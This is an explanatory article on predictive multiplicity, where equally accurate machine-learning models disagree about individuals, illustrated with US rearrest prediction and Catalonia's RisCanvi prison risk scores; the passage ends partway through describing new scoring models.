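# Choosing Among Equally Accurate Models in High-Stakes Machine Learning

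## Why many models can be equally accurate

A predictive model is a rule that a computer fits to past cases and applies to new ones. Courts, hospitals, banks and employers use such models to estimate, for example, whether a released defendant will reoffend, whether a patient will develop heart disease or whether a borrower will repay. Developers usually build several models and keep the most accurate one, which makes the largest share of correct predictions on cases not used in the fitting. In many of these tasks, many models come within about a percentage point of the best but give different answers about the same person. Developers then can't choose a model on accuracy alone, and they often settle on one by chance or habit.

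Statisticians described these near-ties decades ago, but research on what they mean for the people affected is newer and growing fast. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), a systematic review, found 80 papers focused on the subject.

### Training, testing and selection

In the mid-1970s the US Environmental Protection Agency wanted a quick way to tell whether a compound contained chlorine. A chemist could work out a compound's structure from its mass spectrum, a record of the fragments left by ion bombardment, but the agency sampled thousands of compounds a year and had too few chemists. It funded a prediction project and hired the statistician Leo Breiman as a consultant. He later described the project in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (Breiman, 2001).

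The project randomly split 30,000 compounds of known structure into 25,000 for training and 5,000 for testing. Training looks for the version of a model that makes the fewest mistakes on the training cases. A flexible enough model will fit the accidents of those cases along with the lasting pattern, so its score on them will overstate its accuracy on new cases. The test compounds give a fairer measure because they played no part in training. Two standard statistical methods proved hard to adapt to the spectra. A decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, was right about 95% of the time, both for compounds with chlorine and for those without.

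That figure is held-out accuracy, the share of correct predictions on data kept out of training and drawn from the same source. Developers often set aside a further portion of the data, or rotate the portions (cross-validation), to choose settings such as the depth of a tree before the final test. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a good result as a contract about aggregate performance on future cases from the same source as the training data. The contract does not cover any particular individual, and it no longer applies when the source changes.

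### The case for accuracy

Accuracy on held-out data is a stronger criterion than the practice Breiman wanted it to replace. He estimated that 98% of statisticians assumed a mathematical form for the process behind the data and then ran goodness-of-fit tests, which a model either passes or fails. In his seven-variable simulation, the standard tests did not reject a straight-line form until the true relationship was extremely curved. Several incompatible models could all pass, and the tests gave no way to rank them. Held-out accuracy can rank models however different their internal structure, and anyone who has the test cases can recompute it.

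The gains in accuracy can be large. On a standard letter-recognition dataset with 5,000 test cases, Breiman's random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, misclassified 3.4% of the letters, compared with 12.4% for a single tree, or 450 fewer errors. When the prediction is a diagnosis or a credit decision, an error often harms someone directly. Each additional percentage point of error adds 1,000 mistakes per 100,000 decisions, and a developer who chooses a less accurate model owes an explanation to the people affected by the extra errors.

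Shared test sets have also helped the field. *Position* (2025) cites the computer scientist Moritz Hardt's argument that fixed splits between training and test data keep barriers to entry low and produce model rankings that often hold on other datasets and tasks.

Plain accuracy treats all errors as equally serious, so a missed tumour and a needless biopsy each count as one mistake. In *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, Hand (2006) called this an arbitrary choice and suspected that it is rarely appropriate. Developers can fix this by weighting the errors, and a weighted error rate is about as easy to compare and check as a plain one. Near-ties between models are a harder problem because they can also occur under a weighted error rate.

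### The Rashomon set

Breiman named the phenomenon after *Rashomon*, Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four people give incompatible accounts of the same crime. Breiman's simplest example was a linear equation that uses five of 30 variables. There are about 140,000 ways to pick the five, and usually many of the equations come within 1% of the lowest error. He wrote out three such equations as an illustration, and only one variable appears in more than one of them.

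Later researchers turned the phenomenon into a definition. Let H be all the models of some kind, such as all linear models on a given list of features. Let error(h) be the share of predictions that a model h gets wrong, and let h₀ be the model in H with the lowest error. For an error tolerance ε, the Rashomon set is

R(ε) = { h in H : error(h) ≤ error(h₀) + ε }

If the best model errs on 20% of cases and ε is 0.01, every model that errs on at most 21% belongs to the set. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2020) calls this the ε-level set and recommends a tolerance wide enough that the set probably includes whichever model would do best in actual use. A developer can estimate that tolerance from the margin of error on held-out data. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measures the set's size with the Rashomon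 ratio, the fraction of all models in H that belong to the set.

Having many equally accurate models can cause two problems. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different models with equally good held-out performance, and they worry that those models may behave differently on data from elsewhere. Marx and colleagues use the term predictive multiplicity for equally accurate models that give conflicting predictions for the same individuals in the data at hand. Underspecification can occur without predictive multiplicity. Suppose that two blood measurements always rise and fall together in one hospital's records. A model that uses one measurement and a model that uses the other agree about every patient there, and they disagree only at a second hospital, where a different machine takes one of the measurements.

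Multiplicity also differs from ordinary uncertainty about a prediction. Ganesh and colleagues explain that the usual measures of uncertainty average over all the models consistent with the data, while multiplicity concerns only the models good enough that somebody might deploy them.

### Where near-ties come from

Noise in the outcome is a large part of the reason many models have similar accuracy. Whether a released prisoner reoffends within two years depends partly on events that can't be known at the time of release, such as whether the person finds a job. Suppose that chance flips a fraction ρ of all outcomes, with every case equally likely to be affected. A model that had error e before the flips now has error ρ + (1 − 2ρ)e, so the gap between any two models shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2ρ. If 20% of outcomes are flipped, a gap of five percentage points shrinks to three.

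Semenova and colleagues described how random label flips can lead indirectly to many equally accurate models, through the analyst's choices. They proved that the flips raise the variance of a model's errors, which makes performance on the training data a poorer guide to performance on new data. An analyst who sees the model do worse on new data then restricts the search to simpler models, a larger fraction of which are close to the best. They found this larger fraction in 19 datasets and proved it for decision trees under certain assumptions.

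Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, described encountering the effect in New York City, where her team tried to predict manhole fires and explosions from dispatchers' trouble tickets and electrical records that went back to the 1880s. Elaborate methods did no better than logistic regression, which is little more than a weighted sum. Complex neural networks have, however, far outperformed simpler models on tasks such as recognizing a chair in a photograph, where the image determines the answer. Near-ties are therefore common but not universal. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, point out that the Rashomon set can be tiny when a complicated function determines every outcome exactly. But they add that almost any method does well on images of handwritten digits, despite the low noise, because the classes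 are so far apart.

Limited data leaves gaps that models can fill in different ways. When Breiman removed a random 2–3% of the training cases, he could get a quite different decision tree with almost the same test error. Better data can narrow these gaps but cannot remove the noise in the outcome itself.

Overlapping features also make models interchangeable. Hand considered a case where every feature has a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome. If the features are uncorrelated with one another, each explains a further 25% of the variation in the outcome, and four explain all of it. If they correlate at 0.9 with one another, the first explains 25%, the second adds little more than one percentage point, and the total never passes 28%, however many are added. It then hardly matters which of these features a model uses. Their exact weights also matter little, which statisticians call the flat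 maximum effect. With four such features on a common scale, the plain average has a correlation of at least 0.925 with any other weighted average of them. Two scores that are this highly correlated will still put some people on opposite sides of a cut-off.

Many models can also be equally accurate because large neural networks often have more parameters (adjustable numbers) than there are training cases. D'Amour and colleagues compare this to a system of equations with more unknowns than equations. For example, x + y = 10 has infinitely many solutions, and there is no basis in the equation for choosing 3 and 7 over 5 and 5.

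The random seed, the number that starts the computer's random number generator, often determines which solution training reaches. It typically sets a network's initial weights and the order in which the network receives the training cases. Breiman once trained a small network 100 times on simple data with three variables, drawing new random starting weights each time, and got 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

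The seed is the purest example of a much larger class of decisions. Ganesh and colleagues sort developers' choices by how much the developer knows about their effects:

- An intentional choice aims at a known effect, as when a developer adds a penalty during training to reduce bias.
- A conventional choice follows custom or convenience, as when a developer takes a popular model with its usual settings and never checks whether they suit the task.
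- An arbitrary choice has no predictable relation to the finished model, so the developer can learn its effect only by training several models and comparing them.

Most real decisions are partly intentional and partly arbitrary. A developer can defend the intentional part on its merits but has no such defense for the arbitrary part, even though it may have determined the outcome of somebody's case.

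### Counting the disagreements

Marx and colleagues constructed a small example in which equally accurate models disagree as much as possible. Two yes-or-no features divide 100 people into four groups of 25. People with exactly one of the features have the outcome (+), and people with both or neither do not (−). A linear classifier compares a weighted sum of the features with a threshold, and the best ones get only three of the four groups right.

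| Features present | People | True outcome | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 25 | − | − | − | − | + |
| Second only | 25 | + | + | + | − | + |
| First only | 25 | + | + | − | + | + |
| Both | 25 | − | + | − | − | − |
| Total errors | | | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

All four models are 75% accurate, and each is wrong about a different group. Any two of them disagree about 50 people. A and B, for instance, differ on everyone who has the first feature. If A is in use, replacing it with any one of the other models changes 50 predictions, but each of the 100 people would get a different prediction from at least one of those models.

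Marx and colleagues give each of these counts a name. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change by swapping the chosen model for one other model in the Rashomon set, here 50%. Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction at least one model in the set would change, here 100%. For n people with features x₁ to xₙ, and with 1[…] standing for 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false:

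discrepancy = max over h in R(ε) of (1/n) Σ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

ambiguity = (1/n) Σ max over h in R(ε) of 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

The formulas for discrepancy and ambiguity differ only in where they take the maximum. Discrepancy requires a single rival model to produce all the changes, while ambiguity allows a different rival for each person. To compute ambiguity, Marx and colleagues take each person in turn, fit the most accurate linear model that reverses that person's prediction, and check whether its error stays within the tolerance. A developer without such tools can train a few hundred variants and count the conflicts among them. This may reveal multiplicity but cannot rule it out, because the variants are only a sample of the set.

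Accuracy puts a ceiling on discrepancy. When there are only two possible predictions and two models disagree about a person, exactly one of them is wrong. The share of disagreements therefore cannot exceed the two models' error rates added together. The best model's error is error(h₀) and a rival's is at most error(h₀) + ε, so

discrepancy ≤ 2 × error(h₀) + ε

In the 100-person example, the ceiling is twice 25%, or 50%, and the models reach it. If the best model errs 5% of the time and the tolerance is one point, swapping it for a rival can change at most 11% of predictions. If it errs 30% of the time, the ceiling is 61%. Reducing the best model's error therefore leaves less room for conflict, which is another reason to value accuracy. Accuracy offers less protection against ambiguity, which counts every prediction that at least one rival reverses and can go well above the ceiling, as it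 does in the example.

### Why a test set cannot break the tie

The four linear classifiers are exactly tied, and adding a million more people in the same proportions would not break the tie. In practice, ties are usually approximate. If one model scores 81% and another scores 80%, the natural choice is the one with 81%.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, explain how to test statistically whether a language model has deteriorated after engineers modified it to run more efficiently. Both versions answer the same test questions, so only the questions that exactly one version gets right affect the measured difference in accuracy. If the two versions are in truth equally accurate, the standard error of that difference is √(p/N), where N is the number of test questions and p is the share that exactly one version gets right.

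If two models disagree on 17% of 1,000 test cases, the discrepancy Marx and colleagues found in one set of rearrest data, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is √(0.17/1000), or about 1.3 percentage points. A one-point lead means that one model got 90 of the 170 disputed cases right and the other got 80. A fair coin tossed 170 times splits at least that unevenly about half the time. The test would need about 6,800 cases for a one-point lead to equal two standard errors.

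Published comparisons often use test sets too small to establish the leads they claim. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) examined papers from a leading 2023 conference on medical image computing. In the classification papers, the median lead of the top method was one point of accuracy and the median test set had 500 images. Only 13% of these papers backed their conclusions with a significance test. The study estimates that 86% of them had a more than 5% chance of claiming a false lead, and that establishing a one-point lead would take a test set at least eight times larger. Because papers rarely report how often competing methods agree, the study inferred this from other datasets, but the result held when that assumption was varied. Repeated testing adds to the problem, because a developer who scores many models on the same test set and keeps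 the top one will tend to choose a model whose score was partly due to luck.

Failing to find a difference between two models does not prove that they are equal. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026), which compares two image models for gastrointestinal disease, therefore uses an equivalence test. The researchers first set three percentage points as the smallest difference that would matter clinically, then tested whether the data ruled out a difference of that size in either direction. This margin serves the same purpose as ε, and it too depends on a judgement about the application that test scores cannot supply.

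Very large test sets expose small differences, and Kübler and colleagues could confirm drops as small as 0.3 points. In 2006, Hand questioned whether a lead of that size should decide anything. On ten randomly selected datasets, he compared the best published result with linear discriminant analysis, a method from the 1930s. The old method achieved at least 85% of the possible improvement over guessing the most common class. Hand argued that the small remaining advantage was also fragile. He fitted a decision tree and a linear model to early customers from a UK bank's records of two-year loans, then applied both to later customers. The tree began with the lower error cost, but its advantage was fading by around the 40,000th customer. The bank could first have used either model at roughly that point, because it must wait two years to learn how such loans turn out.

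Friedman (2006) made a fair objection to Hand in *Comment*. He accepted that researchers oversell new methods and validate them too loosely, but denied that this shows a lack of important progress. Hand's own figures include a dataset on which the linear method made nearly six times as many errors as the best method. In *Rejoinder*, Hand agreed that there had been substantial advances and doubted only that they were as large in practical problems as their authors often claimed. He made an allowance for Friedman's example of reading handwritten zip codes. Future cases in that task look much like those already collected, whereas borrowers and their circumstances change faster than handwriting does.

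## Predicting rearrest in the United States

Judges in many US courts see a statistical estimate of risk before they decide on release, sentencing or parole. The estimate is usually of rearrest, because courts have records of arrests but not of every crime. A wrong score can keep someone in jail who would not have committed a crime, or free someone who goes on to hurt people. On the most studied datasets, the best models get about a third of cases wrong, so equally accurate models can make different predictions for many people.

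Much of this research uses records that the news organization ProPublica published in 2016, when it investigated a commercial risk score called COMPAS. A few simple rules can match the accuracy of COMPAS. Researchers fit new models to the ProPublica records, so their results apply to the models the data can support, not to COMPAS.

### Searching for the models that disagree most

Marx and colleagues built eight datasets from the ProPublica records and two US Department of Justice studies, one of felony defendants in large urban counties and one of prisoners released in 1994. The outcomes were failure to appear in court and rearrest for any crime, a violent crime or a drug offense. Each dataset had between 5,380 and 114,522 cases and about 20 yes-or-no features, such as being 25 or younger or having at least two prior offenses.

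Marx and colleagues considered only linear classifiers, whose weights work as points for or against a prediction of rearrest. Ordinary software fits such a model by minimizing a smooth substitute for the error rate, because the number of mistakes is hard to minimize. They minimized the number of mistakes directly with integer programming. This method treats each person's prediction as a yes-or-no variable and searches the possible combinations, discarding groups of them that provably can't beat the best solution found so far. If the search finishes, no linear classifier makes fewer mistakes on the training data than the one it found. If it runs out of time (they allowed six hours for each task), it still gives upper and lower limits on the smallest possible number of mistakes. Careless fitting therefore can't explain conflicts with a baseline found this way.

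They computed discrepancy by searching for the linear classifier that disagrees with the baseline on the most people while keeping its error within the tolerance. They computed ambiguity by forcing each person's prediction to flip, one person at a time, and checking whether the extra error stayed within the tolerance.

On the ProPublica data for any rearrest, with a tolerance of one percentage point, discrepancy was 17% and ambiguity was 44%. A court could switch to a model one point less accurate and change the prediction for about one defendant in six, and almost half of defendants would receive a different prediction from at least one near-optimal model. The baseline erred on 32.7% of the training cases, which limited discrepancy to about 66%, far above the observed 17%. Ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53% across the eight datasets, although the baseline's error was between 31% and 38% in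 all of them. A high error rate makes severe conflict possible, but how much occurs depends on the data.

Ambiguity also differed by race. For violent rearrest in the ProPublica data, it was 72.9% among African-Americans and 37.2% among Caucasians, so the choice among models of nearly equal accuracy could change the prediction for about twice as large a share of African-American defendants as Caucasian defendants.

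These figures come from data that Marx and colleagues balanced by duplicating cases with the rarer outcome until they made up half of each dataset. Without this step, a model of violent rearrest could achieve a low error rate by flagging nobody. But balancing also makes each missed case of the rarer outcome count more than each false alarm. The error of about 33% was measured on the balanced data, and should be compared with the 50% error of a coin toss. Marx and colleagues found that balancing had a negligible effect on their measures of multiplicity. A court would still need to know the error and the ambiguity among its own defendants, at the threshold it uses.

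### Worst-case models and ordinary ones

Few developers have the software for such searches, so Marx and colleagues also tried what an ordinary team might do. They fitted 1,100 logistic regressions to the same ProPublica data, varying the strength of two penalties that shrink the weights or remove features. Among the near-optimal models in this pool, ambiguity was only 10% and discrepancy 7%.

The pool gave lower figures because each of its models is the best fit under some penalty, and a slightly different penalty usually changes the weights very little. The Rashomon set also contains linear classifiers that no setting of the penalties would produce.

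One objection is that nobody trains a model to contradict another one, so the 17% and 44% describe what could happen, while the 7% and 10% are closer to what would happen if a second team repeated the work. This objection has some merit, especially against ambiguity, which counts a person the same way whether one contrived model would reclassify them or the models split evenly on them.

The models that disagreed with the baseline are plausible, however. The baseline gave many points for two or more prior offenses and almost none for being 25 or younger. The model that disagreed with it most gave about as many points for youth as for prior offenses, and subtracted a similar number if the current charge was only a misdemeanor. Neither choice would look strange to a judge. On the test data, this model's error was 34.5%, compared with 33.4% for the baseline, and the two disagreed on 15.1% of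 cases. With roughly 1,080 test cases, the standard error of the difference is about 1.2 percentage points, so the test could not rule out that the two models are equally accurate. Real teams also choose different features and types of model, not just different penalty strengths, and a search limited to linear classifiers misses any conflict those choices add.

A secondary goal may not single out one model either. When Marx and colleagues searched the near-optimal models for the smallest gap in accuracy between African-Americans and other groups, 102 models came within one percentage point of the best on that criterion too. They recommend using a secondary goal only when the developer cares about the goal itself, not just to remove the conflict between models.

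Exact searches are slow and, in this form, work only for linear models. In *Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Algorithmic Discrimination*, Ali, Lahoti and Gummadi (2021) replaced them with approximations that run up to 10,000 times faster and can also find conflicting models with curved decision boundaries.

### Conflicting risk estimates

Courts often receive a probability or a risk band instead of a yes or no. Two models that put a person on the same side of the threshold can then give very different impressions of the danger. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun, 2022) illustrates this with two models of artificial data that made the same yes-or-no predictions, although one gave a particular case a probability of 9.3% and the other gave it 40%.

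For real data, the researchers computed a viable prediction range, the lowest and highest risk that any near-optimal model gives a person. They forced the model to give one person a series of risk estimates, such as 10%, 20% and 30%, and recorded how much worse the fit became each time. An estimate counted as conflicting if it could move by at least 20 percentage points from the baseline. They measured fit by log loss, a penalty that grows as a model gives a lower probability to what actually happened. Their tolerance of 1% is therefore not the same as one percentage point of error.

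On the ProPublica data, 51.4% of people had an estimate that conflicted with the baseline's under at least one near-optimal model, but no single near-optimal model gave conflicting estimates for more than 5.4% of people. Because each model changes the estimates of a different small set of people, an official who compares two finished models could easily conclude that they are interchangeable.

People with unusual records were more likely to have conflicting estimates. Across the datasets, fewer than 10% of those who shared their exact features with more than 20 others had conflicting estimates. Equally accurate models can differ widely on a rare profile because it has little effect on overall accuracy, whereas a poor estimate for a common profile is repeated for everyone who shares it. The same mechanism can affect small groups. In experiments with artificial data, Watson-Daniels and colleagues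 made one group smaller and gave it a different relationship between features and outcome, and its ambiguity rose well above the majority's.

### Retraining on resampled data

In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) studied how often a person's prediction would change if the developer had collected slightly different training data, rather than studying the worst case. To imitate fresh samples, they used the bootstrap, which draws cases at random from the training set, with repeats allowed, until the new set is as large as the old one. They trained a model on each of 101 such sets and compared the 101 predictions for each person in the test data.

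Self-consistency is the probability that two of these models, drawn at random, agree about the person. If B₁ of the B models predict rearrest and B₀ do not, then

self-consistency = 1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1))

The measure equals 1 when all the models agree and is about 0.5 when they split evenly. A split of 83 to 18 gives 0.70. It does not depend on whether the person was later rearrested, so the models can all agree and still be wrong.

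With random forests on the ProPublica data, about half the defendants had a self-consistency below 0.7. For nearly a quarter it was close to 0.5, so their predictions depended on little more than which cases the resampling drew. Every one of these models came from a standard method with fixed settings, so they can't be dismissed as models nobody would deploy. However, self-consistency describes only one training procedure and doesn't measure the conflicts that a different procedure would bring.

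Cooper and colleagues found almost identical self-consistency curves for white and non-white defendants. Marx and colleagues did find a racial gap, but they measured it for violent rearrest and with a worst-case search. Watson-Daniels and colleagues found a third pattern for rearrest risk, with ambiguity of 39% for African-Americans, 49% for Caucasians and 98% for Hispanics. Cooper and colleagues would have missed that pattern because they put all non-white defendants in one category. No group was consistently the most exposed across these studies, so a court has to check its own model, using categories fine enough to show differences between groups.

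### Voting and abstaining

One natural remedy is to combine the models' predictions by majority vote. Bagging, which averages over models trained on resampled data, usually makes predictions more stable and more accurate. But a narrow majority can still be arbitrary. If 51 models predict rearrest and 50 do not, training two more could reverse the result.

Cooper and colleagues therefore allowed their ensemble to abstain. It gives the majority prediction only when self-consistency reaches a minimum, which they set at 0.75, so at least 87 of the 101 models must agree. In a layered version, each of the 101 voters is itself a bagged group of 51 models, which removes much of the instability before the final vote. The table gives their results on the ProPublica data, with the figure for non-white defendants before the one for white defendants.

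| Type of model | Error of a single model | Simple ensemble: abstains | Simple ensemble: error on the rest | Layered ensemble: abstains | Layered ensemble: error on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 33.0% / 33.2% | 23.2% / 22.1% | 27.9% / 29.0% | 4.3% / 3.8% | 31.0% / 31.9% |
| Random forest | 36.9% / 35.9% | 53.9% / 53.6% | 23.3% / 23.9% | 10.6% / 10.8% | 32.3% / 30.2% |
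| Decision tree | 38.8% / 38.2% | 62.3% / 64.2% | 24.0% / 22.3% | 12.3% / 14.6% | 32.8% / 31.6% |

The simple ensembles look much more accurate partly because they skip the hardest cases. By these figures, a single random forest would have been wrong about more than 40% of the people for whom the ensemble abstained, so the court loses little information when the ensemble withholds those predictions. But the judge must still decide what to do with the defendant, and with random forests would have to do so without a prediction in more than half of all cases. The layered ensemble abstains far less often but loses much of the gain in accuracy. Its second round of training makes the votes more consistent, but it can also make a weak majority look strong.

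Logistic regression had the lowest single-model error of the three methods and the fewest abstentions. A developer comparing only their accuracy would have chosen it by a few points, but its self-consistency is a much stronger reason to choose it.

### What happened to group disparities

Cooper and colleagues found that, across nearly all the datasets they tested, differences in error between groups became small once they considered the whole collection of models. With logistic regression on the ProPublica data, a single model wrongly flagged 14.7% of non-white defendants and 12.6% of white defendants on average, a gap of 2.1 percentage points. The gap was 3.0 points with the simple ensemble and 1.8 with the layered one. Earlier studies often reported much larger gaps, which Cooper and colleagues attributed to relying on a few individual models, whose error rates for each group vary widely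 between training runs.

In these tables, the false positives and false negatives add up to the total error, so both are shares of everyone in the group. A false positive rate is normally a share of only the people without the outcome. The tables imply that about 49% of non-white defendants had a new arrest, compared with 39% of white defendants, so dividing by the whole group hides part of the disparity. With the usual denominators, the single-model figures become false positive rates of about 29% for non-white and 21% for white defendants, and false negative rates of about 37% and 53%.

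On these data, the ensembles reduced arbitrariness by abstaining, but they did not close the racial gaps in error rates. Under the simple ensemble, false positive rates differed by about 9 percentage points and false negative rates by about 21, compared with 8 and 16 for a single model. A fairness comparison based on two or three individual models may still reflect the luck of the training sample.

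Ali and colleagues argued that fairness rules should equalize only the errors that arise because the data do not determine the best model, not those that come from noise in the outcomes. Their system picks one of the near-optimal models at random for each decision, with probabilities chosen to equalize the groups' error rates among cases on which the models disagree. People on whom the models agree get the same prediction whichever model is picked, and many of the others get some chance of a favorable one. A defendant may reasonably object that a random choice is still arbitrary, even if the system is open about making it.

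### Using one model to correct another

Voting leaves the models unchanged, but Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022) showed in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* that a substantial disagreement between models can be used to improve them. If two models give clearly different risks to many people, they cannot both be right about how many of those people will be rearrested, and the records can show which one is wrong.

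Suppose that models A and B give risks more than ε apart for a share μ of the population. Here ε is a gap in risk, such as 0.2, and not the error tolerance. The correction has three steps:

1. Divide these people into those to whom A gives the higher risk and those to whom B does. At least one of the two groups contains a share of μ/2 or more of the population.
2. Compare the average predictions in that group with the rate of rearrest in the records. The two averages are more than ε apart, so the actual rate must be at least ε/2 away from one of them.
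3. Let Δ be the actual rate minus the average prediction of the model that is further off. Add Δ to each of that model's predictions in the group, and leave its other predictions unchanged.

For a person with outcome y (1 for a new arrest and 0 otherwise) and predicted risk f, the squared error falls by

(y − f)² − (y − f − Δ)² = 2Δ(y − f) − Δ²

The average of y − f over the group is Δ by definition, so the average fall within the group is 2Δ² − Δ² = Δ². Since the group makes up at least μ/2 of the population and Δ is at least ε/2 in size, the model's squared error over the whole population falls by at least

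(μ/2) × (ε/2)² = με²/8

For example, suppose two models differ by more than 0.2 for 200 of 1,000 people. Model A gives the higher risk for 120 of them, averaging 0.60 against model B's 0.30, and 42 of the 120 (35%) are rearrested. Model A's predictions for this group are 0.25 too high on average, so the developer subtracts 0.25 from each. Model A's squared error falls by 0.12 × 0.25², or 0.0075, well above the guaranteed 0.001.

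The developer repeats the comparison and correction until the models disagree about no more than a chosen share of people. Each correction reduces squared error by a guaranteed minimum amount, and squared error cannot fall below zero, so the process must end. In the published algorithm, Roth and colleagues rounded each correction to a grid of fixed values, which halves the guaranteed improvement but helps prevent overfitting. The correction also needs fresh records that were not used to train either model.

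This result is consistent with the searches of Marx and colleagues, who considered only linear classifiers. Adding a correction for one group of people to a linear classifier usually makes it nonlinear. Roth and colleagues concluded that two equally accurate models can disagree substantially and be hard to improve only if the developer stays within a restricted class of models. However, leaving that class makes a model more complicated to use in court, because a score that a clerk could add up on paper becomes two scores and a list of exceptions.

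### What reconciliation cannot settle

Two models can agree and still be wrong. In the 100-person example with four linear classifiers, models A and B disagree about the 50 people who have the first feature. Half of these people have the outcome, so reconciliation would set both models' predicted risk to 50% for all 50 and then stop, even though the second feature determines exactly which of them have the outcome. A comparison with model C would reveal part of the error, but the procedure doesn't require a third model.

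Two reconciled models will also still disagree about a few people. Roth and colleagues give the example of Kasey, a hypothetical man in the disputed 1%. They suggest that an expert panel could examine such cases, or that the decision-maker could use whichever prediction favors him, since few people are affected. Even people outside the 1% may get conflicting decisions, because risks of 49% and 51% count as agreement under most choices of ε but fall on opposite sides of a 50% cut-off.

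The theoretical guarantee also requires a lot of data. The number of cases needed grows roughly as 1/(α³ε²), where α is the share of people about whom the developer will accept disagreement. With α at 5% and ε at 0.1, this comes to 800,000 before constants and logarithmic factors, while the ProPublica data cover about 6,000 people. The guarantee covers the worst case, so the method might still work on smaller datasets, but that has to be tested.

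Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026) ran such a test in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*. They trained logistic regressions, tree-based models and neural networks on the ProPublica data and kept the 25 with the lowest squared error on a validation set. Their procedure repeatedly takes the pairs of models that disagree most and uses the validation set to identify the worse model in each pair. It then moves that model's predictions toward the actual outcomes and the average of all 25 models, and keeps the change only if squared error falls on the validation cases where the two models disagree. Finally, it applies the same correction to test cases where the two models disagree in the same direction.

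Before the corrections, a typical pair of models often gave the same test case risks that differed by more than five percentage points. The corrections reduced the rate of such disagreements by 99.77%. Accuracy was 0.73% lower, in relative terms, than with a plain average of the 25 models. The theory guarantees an improvement in squared error, but the corrections did not produce more correct yes-or-no predictions. By comparison, drawing one of the 25 models at random for each person, a cruder lottery than the one Ali and colleagues proposed, reduced accuracy by 3.29%.

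Pairwise correction can't find a mistake that all the models share, because it uses only the cases where they disagree. Haghighat and colleagues measured local error by comparing each prediction with the outcomes of the 30 most similar people in the validation data, and found that reconciliation reduced it by only 2.11%. They tried two additions. The first adjusts each model's prediction for a person according to its errors on similar people, which reduced local error further but also lowered accuracy on these data. The second treats a case as an outlier when the models' average prediction strongly contradicts the recorded outcome, and changes the record before training. That may suit data with many clerical errors. In rearrest data, however, a surprising outcome is often a real event, such as the arrest of someone whom every model rated as low risk, and changing the record would erase some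 of the cases that a court most needs to know about.

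## Prison risk scores in Catalonia

Catalonia, a region of Spain that runs its own prisons, has scored prisoners' risk since 2009 with a system called RisCanvi ("risk change" in Catalan). In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) compared RisCanvi with new models, using data on people released in 2019. Their preferred replacement was no more accurate, but it missed 31% of reoffenders, while RisCanvi missed 84%. They also built 78 models of similar quality and measured how often these gave the same person conflicting predictions.

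### How prisons use the scores

Catalonia's 13 prisons held 9,583 people in September 2026 (Castaño 2026, *El número de presos en Catalunya crece casi un 25%*). Staff must assess each prisoner every six months, but assessments are often further apart. A short screening form has ten risk factors, and the full form has 43, such as age at first offense, drug dependence, level of education and lack of family support.

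Dribia Data Research's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), an external audit for the Catalan government, describes how RisCanvi turns these answers into scores for five risks: self-harm, violence in prison, breaking the terms of a sentence, violent reoffending and reoffending of any kind. Some of the formulas are simple point systems that experts wrote in 2010. To predict violence in prison, the screening form adds three points each for a history of violence, misconduct in prison and problems with drugs or alcohol. It adds two for lack of money and subtracts three if the prisoner is already serving a sentence. Five points or more means high risk. RisCanvi uses logistic regression to predict reoffending of any kind, the only outcome that Singh and Castillo studied. Cut-offs then divide the full form's result into low, medium and high risk.

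The scores inform decisions about parole, temporary leave and how strictly to hold a prisoner. Staff can overrule them but rarely do. A Catalan official quoted in AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* estimated that the final rating matches the computed one at least 95% of the time. Eticas' *Automating (In)Justice*, an audit done without the government's cooperation, found changes in fewer than 5% of cases. It also reported that prisoners often don't know their own rating. Singh and Castillo cite reports of prosecutors opposing parole by quoting a high score that staff had already lowered.

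### Deciding who reoffended

RisCanvi counts people as reoffenders if they commit a new crime after release and go back to prison for it within five years. Because courts are slow, some people return to prison for a crime that predates their first term, so a return alone does not count as reoffending. Staff labelled past cases by hand, but too rarely to keep the training data up to date.

Singh and Castillo turned the legal rules into a program. It searches each released prisoner's other court cases for the first crime committed after release that led to a conviction, or for a new period of pre-trial detention. The person counts as a reoffender if the earliest of these events falls within five years. Researchers at the Catalan Department of Justice checked random samples of the labels and explained each mistake, and Singh and Castillo revised the program until none remained. The program then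 reproduced the official labels for every release from 2010 to 2015.

The program labelled 17,542 releases from 2010 to 2019, about 17 times as many as RisCanvi's training data contain. The person reoffended after 39% of them. These labels are better evidence of crime than the arrests in the US datasets, since an arrest is not a conviction and police arrest some groups more readily than others. But they leave out any crime that went undetected or did not lead to prison.

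Singh and Castillo trained their models on earlier releases and tested them on the 1,881 releases of 2019, which is closer to real use than a random split. Because outcomes took five years to observe, by 2019 they were fully known only for people released between 2010 and 2014. For those released between 2015 and 2018, a developer could know who had already reoffended but not who else would. The training set therefore contained all 8,177 releases from the first period but only the 1,958 known reoffenders from the second. Reoffenders made up about 55% of the training set and 29% of the test set.

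### Weights that only point one way

The new models are scoring systems that a person could calculate by hand. Singh and Castillo coded each of the 43 factors as 0, 0.5 or 1, with higher values meaning greater expected risk. Each factor gets a whole-number weight, and the model predicts reoffending if the weighted sum passes a threshold. Singh and Castillo chose the weights with SLIM, a form of integer programming like the one Marx and colleagues used.

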